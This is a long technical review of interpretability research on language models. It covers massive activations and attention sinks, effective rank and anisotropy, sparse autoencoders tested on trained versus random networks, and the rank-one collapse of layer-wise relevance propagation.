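Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, linked massive activations to the low entropy that Skean and colleagues had found in middle layers. They ran 7,500 school mathematics problems through six models with 410 million to 8 billion parameters, and checked single prompts in models with up to 120 billion. They computed entropy from the squared singular values of the token matrix. It fell steeply at the layers where the first token's norm jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Layer-to-layer changes in the norm and the entropy had an average correlation of −0.9. In Pythia, the pattern appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000. In Gemma 7B, the first token's vector also ends up much longer than the others, but this happens because the model starts with long vectors and shrinks all but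 the first.

They also proved that the fall is unavoidable once one token is long enough. Let M be the squared length of the first token and R the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Let α, between 0 and 1, be the share of R that lies along the first token's direction. Then the largest singular value of the token matrix satisfies

σ₁² ≥ M + αR

The largest squared singular value, σ₁², is the maximum of |Xv|² over unit vectors v. Choosing v along the first token gives M from the first row and αR from the rest, so σ₁² ≥ M + αR.

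If one of 100 tokens has norm 1,000 and the rest have norm 1, then M is 1,000,000 and R is 99. The squared singular values sum to 1,000,099, and the largest, σ₁², is at least 1,000,000, or at least 99.99 per cent of the total. The entropy is then at most 0.0015, so the effective rank is at most 1.0015.

But the theorem puts no limit on how much the other 99 tokens differ. They could all be at right angles to one another, and deleting the first row would then raise the effective rank from 1.0 to 99. These differences also remain available to later layers, because a pre-norm transformer rescales each token separately before each layer, so the first token's length doesn't affect the scale of the others. A near-zero entropy is therefore weak evidence of compression in the ordinary sense. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) interprets such a fall in its baseline model as a collapse of the token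 representations into a low-rank subspace, and reports that a design with narrower middle layers avoids it. One dominant token would explain the baseline's entropy equally well.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause the compression by removing what the first feed-forward layer adds to the first token in Llama 3 8B, leaving everything else unchanged. The first token's norm stayed within a factor of two of the other tokens' norms, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02, and no attention sinks formed. Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B build up their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared only when they removed all the stages.

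How much diversity the operation restored depends on the units of the entropy, which the paper gives in bits but also calls normalised. If the values are in bits, an entropy of 0.5 means an effective rank of 1.4, which is close to a single direction. If 0.5 means half of the maximum, a prompt of 200 tokens has an effective rank of about 14. Either way, something besides the massive activation keeps the effective rank low. A component shared across tokens is an obvious candidate, and subtracting the mean would test it.

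There is a similar hint in protein models. In a correction, *Towards Understanding the Shape of Representations in Protein Language Models* (2025) removed the start and end markers, whose embeddings have outlying norms, from its analysis of two model families. The effective dimension went up, but it still expanded and contracted across the layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that linear probes and text-embedding benchmarks give their best results at 25 to 75 per cent of a model's depth, and suggest that compression makes features easier to read. Compression does occur at those depths, but it is doubtful that it causes the better results. Lengthening the first token's vector doesn't change the other tokens' vectors, so a probe that reads those isn't working in a compressed space. Running the same probes on the altered Llama would show whether the massive activation contributes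 to their performance.

### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives most of the attention from many heads regardless of its meaning. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) found that the first token has a large norm in the residual stream but unusually small key and value vectors. It receives so much attention because the angle between its key and the other tokens' queries is small. Because its value vector is small, a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

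Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues adopt one explanation for sinks, which is that they prevent over-mixing, the repeated averaging that leads to rank collapse. If heads place 90 per cent of their attention on a token whose value vector is zero and spread the rest evenly, the attention branch shrinks to a tenth of its scale. In the earlier 36-layer example, a branch of that size left the tokens with a similarity of 0.26 instead of 0.98. In Gemma 7B, changing one token does affect the others less when the prompt begins with the usual start marker, which acts as a sink.

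Massive activations and attention sinks usually occur together, but either can occur without the other. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one part of the setup at a time.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
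| Entry-by-entry squashing instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each channel of the attention output, set by the token's current vector | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Training only on predictions beyond position 1,024 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

In the second and third rows the activations shrink while the sinks remain. In the last row most sinks disappear while the activations grow tenfold. The gate removes both, which fits the idea that a sink serves to switch a head off and is unnecessary when the gate can do so instead. Sun and colleagues emphasise a related function, that sinks help heads concentrate attention on nearby tokens.

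This limits the conclusion from the Llama experiment. Removing the massive activation also removed the sinks because they depended on it in that trained model. A model trained under different conditions can produce sinks without it. The extreme fall in entropy, which follows algebraically from the massive activation, is also a by-product of common design choices, and models without the large activations predict text just as well.

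### Effective ranks of 90 and 60 per cent

Wang and colleagues computed effective rank from the unsquared singular values of the pooled, mean-centred dataset matrix described earlier, after excluding vectors with extreme norms. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream had an effective rank of 3,611, or 88 per cent of its 4,096 dimensions. The attention outputs, before being added to the stream, had an effective rank of 2,506, or 61 per cent.

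The table shows how data preparation changes the effective rank, computed from squared singular values, of three artificial prompts of 100 tokens. The first has the dominant token from the example above, with all tokens at right angles to each other. In the second, every token is the sum of a common vector of length 10 and its own unit vector, and all these vectors are at right angles to each other. The third has really lost directions, because its tokens are unit vectors spread evenly over only ten directions, with half the tokens along each direction pointing the opposite way.

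| Preparation | One dominant token | Shared component | Only ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Subtract the mean | 1.0 | 99 | 10 |
| Remove the first token | 99 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Remove the first token, then subtract the mean | 98 | 98 | 10 |
| Rescale every token to length one, then subtract the mean | 99 | 99 | 10 |

A dominant token has to be removed before the mean is computed, because subtracting the mean does not correct for it and can make the other tokens more similar. In the first prompt, the mean is almost exactly one hundredth of the long vector, so it has a length of 10. Subtracting it gives each of the other 99 tokens the same large component, which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.99.

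Wang and colleagues excluded vectors whose norm was more than five standard deviations from the average. If one token in 1,024 is massive and the rest have similar norms, the massive token's norm is about 32 standard deviations above the average, however large it is, and the rule excludes it. In a prompt of 20 tokens, it would be only 4.4 standard deviations above, because it inflates the standard deviation. The rule fails whenever more than about one token in 26 is massive, so excluding tokens by position is safer for short prompts.

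Pooling tokens across prompts raises the effective rank further, because a single prompt of 100 tokens can span at most 100 of Llama's 4,096 dimensions. If each prompt used only 40 directions, but different prompts used different ones, a hundred prompts could together span nearly the whole space while each prompt's token matrix had rank 40. A pooled figure of 90 per cent is therefore compatible with low-dimensional prompts, even without massive activations.

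Squaring the singular values makes a smaller difference here. If each singular value is smaller than the one before by a constant factor, and the last is a fifth of the first, the effective rank is 90 per cent of the dimension without squaring and 71 per cent with it. Squaring therefore cannot explain a gap between 90 per cent and nearly zero.

The figure of 90 per cent is also less universal than Wang and colleagues suggest. Their appendix lists effective ranks for other models and texts, given here with their share of the width:

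| Model and text | Residual stream | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, mixed English text | 2,327 (91%) | 1,670 (65%) |
| GPT-2, mixed English text | 656 (85%) | 515 (67%) |
| Qwen3 8B, Chinese text | 3,140 (77%) | 2,356 (58%) |
| Qwen3 8B, computer code | 2,000 (49%) | 2,410 (59%) |
| Qwen3 4B, mixed English text | 990 (39%) | 1,122 (44%) |

In the last two rows, the residual stream has a lower effective rank than the attention outputs. This might be because the exclusion rule missed massive activations on frequent tokens such as newlines, though nobody seems to have checked. Code may also vary in fewer ways than mixed text.

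The lower rank of attention outputs is better evidence of a real loss of directions, because it remains after centring and after excluding outliers. But part of the reduction would occur without training. The output matrix projects the joined head outputs back into the residual stream. If its entries were independent Gaussians, many of its singular values would be small, and its effective rank by the same formula would be about 80 per cent of its width. Head outputs that filled the space evenly would then have an effective rank of about 80 per cent after projection, so only the further drop to 60 per cent needs another cause. Wang and colleagues trace much of the decline to the trained output matrix and suggest that different heads write to overlapping subspaces. They also link the low rank to SAE features that never activate.

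The residual stream can still span many dimensions because it sums contributions from many layers, which may use different subspaces.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the faint directions. They projected the activations onto their leading singular directions and measured how well the model still predicted text. For attention outputs, 39.1 per cent of the dimensions were enough to recover 99 per cent of the performance lost when the activations were set to zero. The residual stream needed 96.9 per cent. So Llama uses nearly all directions of its residual stream over a large body of text. This is compatible with a Jacobian that has an effective rank of about seven, because the model could still depend on only a few directions for any one input.

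### Where the shared directions come from

Removing massive tokens leaves some anisotropy, which has several proposed origins, including word frequency. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) recounts that Mu and Viswanath found a common mean vector and a few dominant directions in trained word embeddings, and that these reflected word frequency more than meaning. Anisotropy in embeddings varies widely between models. Of the six recent models that *Kronecker Embeddings* compares, GPT-OSS-120B had about 60 times as much as the next highest.

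Bernas and colleagues propose that training reinforces whatever directions already dominate the activations. They treat the activations around a frequent token as points near a curved surface. Close to the token, most variation runs along the surface and very little is due to its curvature. The gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of products of error signals and activations, so training changes the matrix mostly in the directions along the surface. Later layers then rely more on those directions, which further strengthens the gradients along them.

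To test this, they took the leading directions of early activations in ten language models and measured how much of the weight gradient fell along them. Early in training, these directions typically had far more gradient energy per dimension than other directions, often ten times as much or more. The effect was weaker late in training.

But much of this result would appear even if the error signals were pure noise, because the gradient would still be larger along directions in which the activations vary more, in proportion to their variance. Bernas and colleagues matched the subspaces by number of dimensions, not by variance, so their comparison doesn't show that learning favours these directions more than their variance alone would predict. The result does support the feedback loop, in which large variance leads to large updates, but it doesn't explain how the imbalance started.

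Attention itself is another possible cause. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compares transformers with state-space models such as Mamba, which carry a running summary of the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. On about 500,000 tokens of web text, the transformers' first principal component explained a much larger share of the variance, and their effective rank was lower in all but the final layers. In Jamba2, which combines both kinds of layer, the first component's share rose after each attention layer and fell over the Mamba layers that followed. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz conclude that attention is the main cause.

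Massive activations could produce much of this contrast. Their sample contained 1,500 texts, so about one token in 333 was the first in its text, and their description of the measurements doesn't mention excluding these tokens. If first tokens were 100 times as long as the others and all pointed the same way, they would account for about 97 per cent of the total variance. The transformers' other tokens could then be as evenly spread as Mamba's. Repeating the measurement without first tokens would show how much of the difference remains.

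Their other experiments suggest that the difference matters little for what the models represent. Passing a layer's activations through a narrow autoencoder damaged both kinds of model's predictions to a similar degree. Probes restricted to a few dimensions recovered facts such as a person's occupation equally well from both, and deleting the leading principal components reduced the probes' accuracy about equally. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz computed the components for these tests on tokens inside sentences about the facts. Few of those tokens would be first tokens, so the dominant direction they deleted is probably not the one that first tokens create in web text.

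It is also unclear whether anisotropy harms a model. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports that several groups linked low effective rank and high anisotropy to declining performance in the smaller Pythia models. But Bernas and colleagues cite work in which keeping or increasing anisotropy during training improved results.

### Cosine similarity, principal components and similarity scores

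A large shared component compresses cosine similarities into a narrow range. In the example with m ten times as long as e, unrelated tokens score 0.990, and tokens whose own parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5 score 0.995. After subtracting m, the scores are 0 and 0.5. Mu and Viswanath also removed the leading principal components, which improved performance on language tasks. Removing them is riskier for interpretability, since a leading component may contain the property under study.

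A massive activation can still dominate after a prompt's token vectors are averaged. If the first of 100 tokens has norm 1,000 and the other 99 are unrelated vectors of norm 1, the first contributes a vector of length 10 to the average, and the rest together contribute one of length about 0.1. Two prompts that share only this first token vector would have a cosine similarity of about 0.9999. Subtracting the mean over many prompts fixes this only if all prompts have the same length. The first token's contribution has length 20 in a prompt of 50 tokens and 5 in one of 200, so with mixed lengths the first principal component of the centred data would mostly encode prompt length, which a researcher could easily mistake for a feature of the text.

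Scores that compare whole representations have the same weakness. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the table of dot products between all pairs of inputs in one network with the same table in another, after centring. The score is 1 if the tables match up to scale. Suppose two models represent 100 tokens with the same orthogonal vectors of norm 1, except that the first token has norm 1,000 in one model. The CKA is 0.10, and removing the first token raises it to 1. If the first token has norm 1,000 in both models, the CKA is above 0.999 whatever the directions of the other 99 vectors.

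Ben-Artzy and Schwartz whitened the data, rescaling it so that every direction has the same variance. This prevents one direction from dominating the score, but it also magnifies low-variance directions that may be mostly noise. They also compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in the two models. A token with massive activations has little effect on this measure beyond its own neighbour list and a few others. The overlap between Pythia and Mamba was high at matching depths, and Pythia reached it within about 4 per cent of its training.

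A rule that excludes only long vectors can miss the attention sink. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) studied the value vectors that heads combine, where the sink is an outlier because it is unusually short. Including the sink made it harder to separate the tokens a head attends to most from the rest, and this one token caused most of the disruption. Excluding the first position works whether the sink's vector is long or short, but delimiter tokens with massive activations need a separate check of the norms.

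To test whether directions have been lost, one should therefore remove first tokens and other outliers, then subtract the mean, computing the effective rank after each step for both single prompts and the pooled data. If the rank recovers when the first token is removed, that token was keeping it low, and if it recovers only after centring, the cause was a shared component. If it stays low through both steps, as it does for attention outputs, the vectors do occupy few directions. Projecting the activations onto the leading directions and rerunning the model then shows whether the model needs the weaker directions that the projection removed.

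## Sparse autoencoders on low-rank and random activations

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces its own list of candidate features, which are hidden units called latents. People can describe what many latents respond to. SAEs can score almost as well on untrained networks as on trained ones, although researchers have treated such descriptions as evidence that the network learned the concepts described.

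### Superposition and the argument from a successful SAE

SAEs rest on the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues proposed in 2022 to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts features as in superposition if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to within a stated error. Under this definition, neurons can respond to several features without superposition, because rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can make every neuron respond this way without making the directions overlap.

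For example, a layer can store two features in one dimension. Each feature is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and the layer stores only their difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that outputs ReLU(h) for the first feature and ReLU(−h) for the second is wrong only when both are active, which happens with probability p². For p = 0.05, this decoder explains about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains only half, however rare the features are. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare and the decoder is nonlinear, and a linear probe can do badly on a feature that the layer stores well.

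The argument from a successful SAE to learned features has roughly four premises:

1. A layer's activations are sums of a few feature directions, drawn from a set much larger than the number of dimensions.
2. An SAE that rebuilds the activations accurately from a few latents has found those directions.
3. If a short description predicts when a latent is active, the latent represents the concept described.
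4. The network acquired these concepts in training and computes with them.

Researchers support the second premise with reconstruction error and the third with automatic interpretability scores. Neither measurement directly tests the fourth, because a network could contain describable features that come straight from its input.

### Similar scores for trained and random models

Heap and colleagues tested this possibility on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each trained model, on its step-0 version and on two norm-matched random versions. As a control, they also used the trained model with its token embeddings replaced by Gaussian noise, redrawn at each occurrence so that no token had a consistent vector.

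A language model read passages that activate a latent and wrote a description of it. A language model then saw passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks matched the latent's activity. The latent's score is the probability that a correctly marked passage ranks above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. Scoring above chance required a consistent vector for each token, which random layers provided without training.

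The interpretability scores were also insensitive to SAE quality. In Pythia 1B, SAEs with only two latents per activation dimension and four latents active at a time reconstructed the activations much less accurately but scored similarly.

Examples suggest that the random models' latents detect specific tokens regardless of their meaning. One latent in the step-0 model responds to the token "trainers", whether it refers to tennis coaches, medical training equipment or shoes. Another, in layer 20 of a norm-matched model, responds to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Its automatic description, about entities with authority over something, is wrong.

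Heap and colleagues measured this narrowness with token entropy. They took the passages that activate a latent most strongly, added up its activity for each distinct token, and computed the entropy of the tokens' shares of the total. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of zero, and the value rises as its activity spreads over more tokens. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models but not in the random models, where it was usually lower.

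The noise control had consistently high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstraction. Entropy is more informative when combined with interpretability. In random versions of Pythia 6.9B, latents that responded to more tokens had worse descriptions. Only the trained model had latents that responded to many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

Dictionary size may partly explain why the gap between trained and random models narrows in larger models. With 64 latents per activation entry, the SAE for Pythia 6.9B has 262,144 latents, about five for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The SAE for Pythia 70M has 32,768, fewer than one per token. But when Heap and colleagues varied the number of latents for Pythia 160M from about 12,000 to 98,000, the ranking of the model versions stayed the same, though the size of the gap could still have changed.

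### How random layers preserve or create sparse structure

A linear layer preserves superposition whatever its weights. Suppose an input is x = Dz + noise, where z holds the feature strengths, most of them zero, and the columns of D are the feature directions. Multiplying by a weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + W·noise

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths z are the same and just as sparse.

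To study nonlinear layers, Heap and colleagues built artificial data with 512 features in 256 dimensions and about five features active at a time. They passed the data through a random network with one hidden ReLU layer and trained SAEs on the network's inputs and outputs. The SAEs could reconstruct the input data much more sparsely than Gaussian noise with the same mean and spread. This difference was much smaller for the outputs, which suggests that random networks produce fairly sparse outputs from almost any input. Word embeddings also became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through such a network.

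Part of this apparent creation of structure might have a trivial cause. A single always-active latent can reconstruct the positive component that ReLU outputs share. If the explained variance is calculated without subtracting the mean, this alone would raise it.

Heap and colleagues leave open whether preservation or creation matters more in transformers. Their noise control suggests that preservation explains the interpretability scores. Layers might turn noise into something sparse, but no description of the text could predict the result, because the noise is unrelated to the text.

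A random network can preserve token identity only if its correlation map is not degenerate, because a degenerate map makes nearly all pairs of tokens equally similar. This is an inference from the theory, and Heap and colleagues do not make the connection. If two occurrences of the same token in different contexts have a similarity of 0.95, and different tokens are orthogonal, the squared distance between different tokens is 20 times that between occurrences of the same token. Iterating the ReLU correlation map for 32 layers lowers this ratio to about 2.3. With skip connections that carry 90 per cent of the squared length at each layer, the ratio is still about 11, so an SAE could easily group vectors by token.

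The calculation leaves out attention, which mixes more context into each vector. Still, it predicts that SAEs on deep random networks will find fewer single-token latents if the skip connections are weak or absent, which would be easy to test.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches for features in the individual entries of activation vectors, without an SAE. Random versions of three language models scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained versions, where 0.5 is chance. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to random projections preserving similarities between input embeddings. But the search found no coherent features in the random models. An SAE has an advantage here because it can learn directions that combine many entries, and nothing in a random network would make a token align with any particular entry.

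### Tests on which trained models do better

Heap and colleagues raise the possibility that a random network performs a simple computation, preserving and perhaps sharpening the sparse structure of its input, and that an SAE describes this correctly. If so, the first three premises could hold even for a random network. The fourth still fails, so a good score is not evidence of learning.

Another reply is that other tests clearly separate trained models from random ones. *SAEBench* compared SAEs from layer 10 of Pythia 1B with SAEs from the same layer of its untrained (step-0) version. The trained model's SAEs scored only slightly higher on automatic interpretability but much higher on sparse probing, which predicts a label such as a text's topic or language from a few latents. The random model's latents predicted these labels little better than single entries of its activation vectors, and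 sometimes worse. Linear probes on the complete activation vectors were 94 per cent accurate for the trained model and 84 per cent accurate for the random one. Random layers therefore preserve much of the information needed to recognise a topic or language, but the SAE does not isolate it in a few latents.

The trained model also did much better on spurious correlation removal, a test that deletes latents linked to one attribute, such as gender, to make a classifier rely on another, such as profession. This result now looks like weaker evidence. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tracked SAEBench scores during SAE training to check whether they distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. Shi and colleagues report that the spurious correlation removal score fell during training for two of four SAEs. On artificial data, an SAE with exactly correct features scored below 11 of 35 trained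 ones on the same test.

Board games allow a stricter test because the correct features are known. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on transformers trained on chess transcripts. One measure, coverage, is how well the best single latent detects each property of the board. The other is how well the most precise latents together reconstruct the position.

| Method | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
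|---|---|---|
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| SAE on a random model | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The trained model contains board information that the random one lacks, but the SAE captures only part of it, since the probes do much better. Superficial cues can also inflate scores. At layer 1, board reconstruction reached 0.52 when the test included pieces still on their starting squares, but fell to 0.01 without them. Probes on a random model predicted castling rights with a score of 0.89, because these rights correlate with the move number and the form of the transcript.

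Heap and colleagues doubt that chess results carry over to language. A word like "serendipitous" is rare and has its own meaning, so the sparse structure of text already matches many concepts. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not correspond to any rare symbol in the transcript. A random network can therefore pass on many language concepts just by preserving token identity, but it would have to compute most chess concepts. This suggests that a better test for language models would score only concepts that no single token identifies.

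Bricken and colleagues (2023) did find a clear difference in automatic interpretability between trained and random transformers with a single layer. This fits the relatively low scores that Heap and colleagues found for small random models, so the problem may depend on scale.

### Known features and frozen autoencoders

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested the second premise on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and summed about 20 of them to make each sample. The SAEs had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active on average. A feature counted as recovered if some latent's output direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it.

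When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained around 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost no features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, so the task was possible. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43 per cent and the other three designs 7 to 9 per cent, although all of them explained about 71 per cent of the variance.

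The low figures in the second setting partly reflect how rare most features were. Activation probabilities ranged from about 6 per cent to one in 300,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The most common 8 per cent of features therefore account for about 55 per cent of all activations, and the most common 43 per cent for about 99 per cent. The SAEs recovered mostly common features, so they captured far more of the activity than the low figures suggest. Rarity does not explain the failure in the first setting, where good reconstruction was not evidence that the features were correct.

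Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations, where the correct features are unknown. The first version kept the decoder at its random starting directions. The second let each decoder direction change but kept its cosine similarity to the starting direction at 0.8 or above. The third froze the encoder directions, which determine what each latent responds to, and trained only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for the BatchTopK design at layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. Causal editing tests whether swapping latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language people speak there.

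| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | Probing with five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary scores for restricted and fully trained SAEs are, respectively, 0.87 and 0.90 for automatic interpretability, 0.69 and 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 and 0.72 for causal editing. No single restricted version matches the trained SAE on all three measures, since the probing score comes from the version with a frozen decoder and the editing score from the version whose decoder was kept near its initial values. Across the two models and three layers tested, fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.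 The interpretability scores come from single runs.

A latent restricted to a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can also still move substantially toward a feature. As a unit vector, it can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, so it can reach a similarity of about 0.6 with whatever feature it learns, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out close alignment with the feature, but a latent can be useful with much weaker alignment. Their tighter limit of 0.95 still allows a similarity of 0.31, and the causal editing score fell only to 0.68.

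Both versions with a restricted decoder have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on this, so good scores for these versions are not very surprising. Freezing the encoder is a harder test, and only about 30 per cent of the resulting latents had interpretability scores above 0.7. Shi and colleagues point out that every version keeps some trained parts. They also cite Makelov and colleagues (2025), who tested whether editing a few latents could change which of two names GPT-2 chose to complete a sentence. A frozen decoder did much worse than a trained one in that test.

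Randomising the model and freezing the SAE answer different questions:

| Test | Random part | Parts still trained | Conclusion if the score stays high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model | the model's weights | the whole SAE | the score does not require a trained model |
| Noise inputs | the vector for each occurrence of a token | model and SAE | the score does not require information about the text |
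| Frozen decoder | the directions used for rebuilding | model and encoder | the score does not require learned decoder directions |
| Frozen encoder | the directions used for detection | model, thresholds and decoder | the score does not require learned detection directions |

Sparse probing distinguishes trained models from random ones quite well, but it does poorly at distinguishing SAEs with trained decoders from SAEs with frozen ones. It could therefore be a reasonable measure of what a model contains but a poor measure of whether the SAE has found the right directions.

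### Stability across training runs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, propose checking whether a feature reappears when the SAE is retrained from different random weights. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 activations. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if some latent in that run had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

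On a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents collapsed over a wide range of similarity thresholds, even though latents could still have high interpretability scores. Measuring stability therefore revealed a difference from the trained model that the interpretability scores did not. But the test used an ordinary random initialisation, and Heap and colleagues found that norm-matched random models resemble trained ones more closely. The small dictionary may also matter, because GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens, three times the number of latents, and different runs on the random model might have learned latents for different tokens. A dictionary with several latents per token could make the random model's features more stable.

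These results also bear on lazy training, which Korznikov and colleagues offer as a possible explanation for their own results. In lazy training, decoder directions stay close to their random starts, and the SAE improves mostly through small adjustments to them. They had observed this in the first tenth of training. If two latents start in unrelated directions and move towards the same feature only until their similarity to the start is 0.8, their similarity to each other is 0.36, too low to count as a match. At least half of the features in Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs must have moved well beyond that limit. The two papers used different models and SAE designs, so lazy training could still occur elsewhere.

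Stable features mattered more for the model's predictions than unstable ones, although a feature's stability does not establish that the network uses it. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable or unstable features from the reconstruction, taking four times as many unstable features because they are active less often. Deleting the unstable features still damaged the reconstruction and next-token prediction much less. The word "substring" also appeared in 39 per cent of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

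### Dead and unstable features in low-rank activations

Low effective rank causes a different problem for SAEs, which is that many latents may never become active. Wang and colleagues call a latent dead if it is inactive on all of 10 million tokens. In a public set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, they found that dead latents were most common where the effective rank was lowest, which was in the attention outputs of every layer and the feed-forward outputs of the last two.

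Random starting directions seem to fit poorly with activations that occupy only part of the space. In a TopK SAE, each example activates and trains only the latents that respond most strongly to it. A latent that starts with weak responses can therefore stay inactive on every example and never improve.

This can't be the whole explanation. If the attention outputs were spread evenly over a subspace with exactly 60 per cent of the 4,096 dimensions, nearly every random direction would have between 57 and 63 per cent of its squared length inside that subspace. All latents would then start with almost the same disadvantage, and few would consistently rank below the others. Uneven variance within the subspace could matter more, because a latent pointing towards low-variance directions would rarely be among the strongest. Wang and colleagues describe the causal mechanism as unresolved and mention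 competition between features and optimisation dynamics as possibilities.

Their remedy, Active Subspace Initialization, changes only the starting weights. They compute the singular value decomposition of a sample of activations and collect the leading directions as the columns of a matrix V. They then project the random decoder directions, stored as the rows of W_D, onto the subspace that V spans, and copy them to the encoder:

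W_D ← W_D V Vᵀ, W_E = W_Dᵀ

Wang and colleagues reduced the share of dead latents from 87 per cent to below 1 per cent in SAEs with about a million latents, trained on Llama's attention outputs. Many latents still died at that size with the new starting weights alone, so they also replaced the standard Adam optimiser with SparseAdam. Adam keeps updating an inactive latent from old gradients, which can make it even less useful. SparseAdam updates only the latents that currently receive a gradient.

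Fewer dead latents do not necessarily mean more real features. A common alternative to the new starting weights is to add a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct the part of the activation that the active latents miss. At the largest sizes, this method left fewer dead latents than the new starting weights alone but reconstructed activations less well, so many of the revived latents contributed little. Where activations fill most of the space, as they do in most residual streams, the new starting weights made only a marginal difference.

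Low rank may also explain why some live latents are unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the decoder directions of unstable features had an effective rank of 59 to 65 per cent of the dimension, compared with about 80 per cent for stable ones. The individual features changed from run to run, but the subspace they spanned stayed largely the same. The researchers suggest low-rank attention outputs as one possible source of such subspaces.

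In an artificial example, 80 features were placed in general position in 32 dimensions and another 20 in a single plane. Separately trained SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature that one SAE learned in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs. Because the 20 features share two dimensions, several sets of directions can reconstruct the data about equally well, and the random initialization determines which set an SAE learns. For a group like this, interpreting or editing the shared subspace would be more reliable than giving each latent its own meaning.

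## Attribution through many layers

Some attribution methods replace the gradient with their own rule for passing credit backwards from an output. In a deep network, several of these rules each produce nearly the same explanation for every output, even when the network distinguishes between the outputs.

### How relevance passes backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the score of one output, such as the class "cat". It divides this score among the units of the last hidden layer, then the layer before, and so on back to the input. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) describes the guiding principle as conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the original score. For an image, the result is a saliency map showing the relevance of each pixel.

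Suppose a unit receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs, where each contribution is an activation times a weight. The basic rule, LRP-z, divides each contribution by their sum, 2, so the inputs' shares are 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The z⁺ rule ignores negative contributions, so the shares are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

For a fixed input, both rules are linear. If the matrix Z_l holds the shares at layer l and v selects the output to explain, the relevance at the input is

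r = Z₁Z₂⋯Zₙ v = Cv

If C has rank one, we can write C = cγᵀ, so Cv = (γ·v)c. The choice of output affects only the number γ·v. Researchers usually rescale saliency maps before looking at them, so the maps for "cat" and "dog" would be identical, except perhaps for their sign.

### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, argue that the z⁺ rule leads to this outcome. Their theorem concerns a sequence of non-negative matrices of bounded size that converges to a limit. If the limit has no zero columns and no two of its columns are orthogonal, the product of the matrices converges to a matrix of rank one. Each column of A₁A₂ is a mixture of the columns of A₁ with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone that those columns span, and every further matrix narrows the cone.

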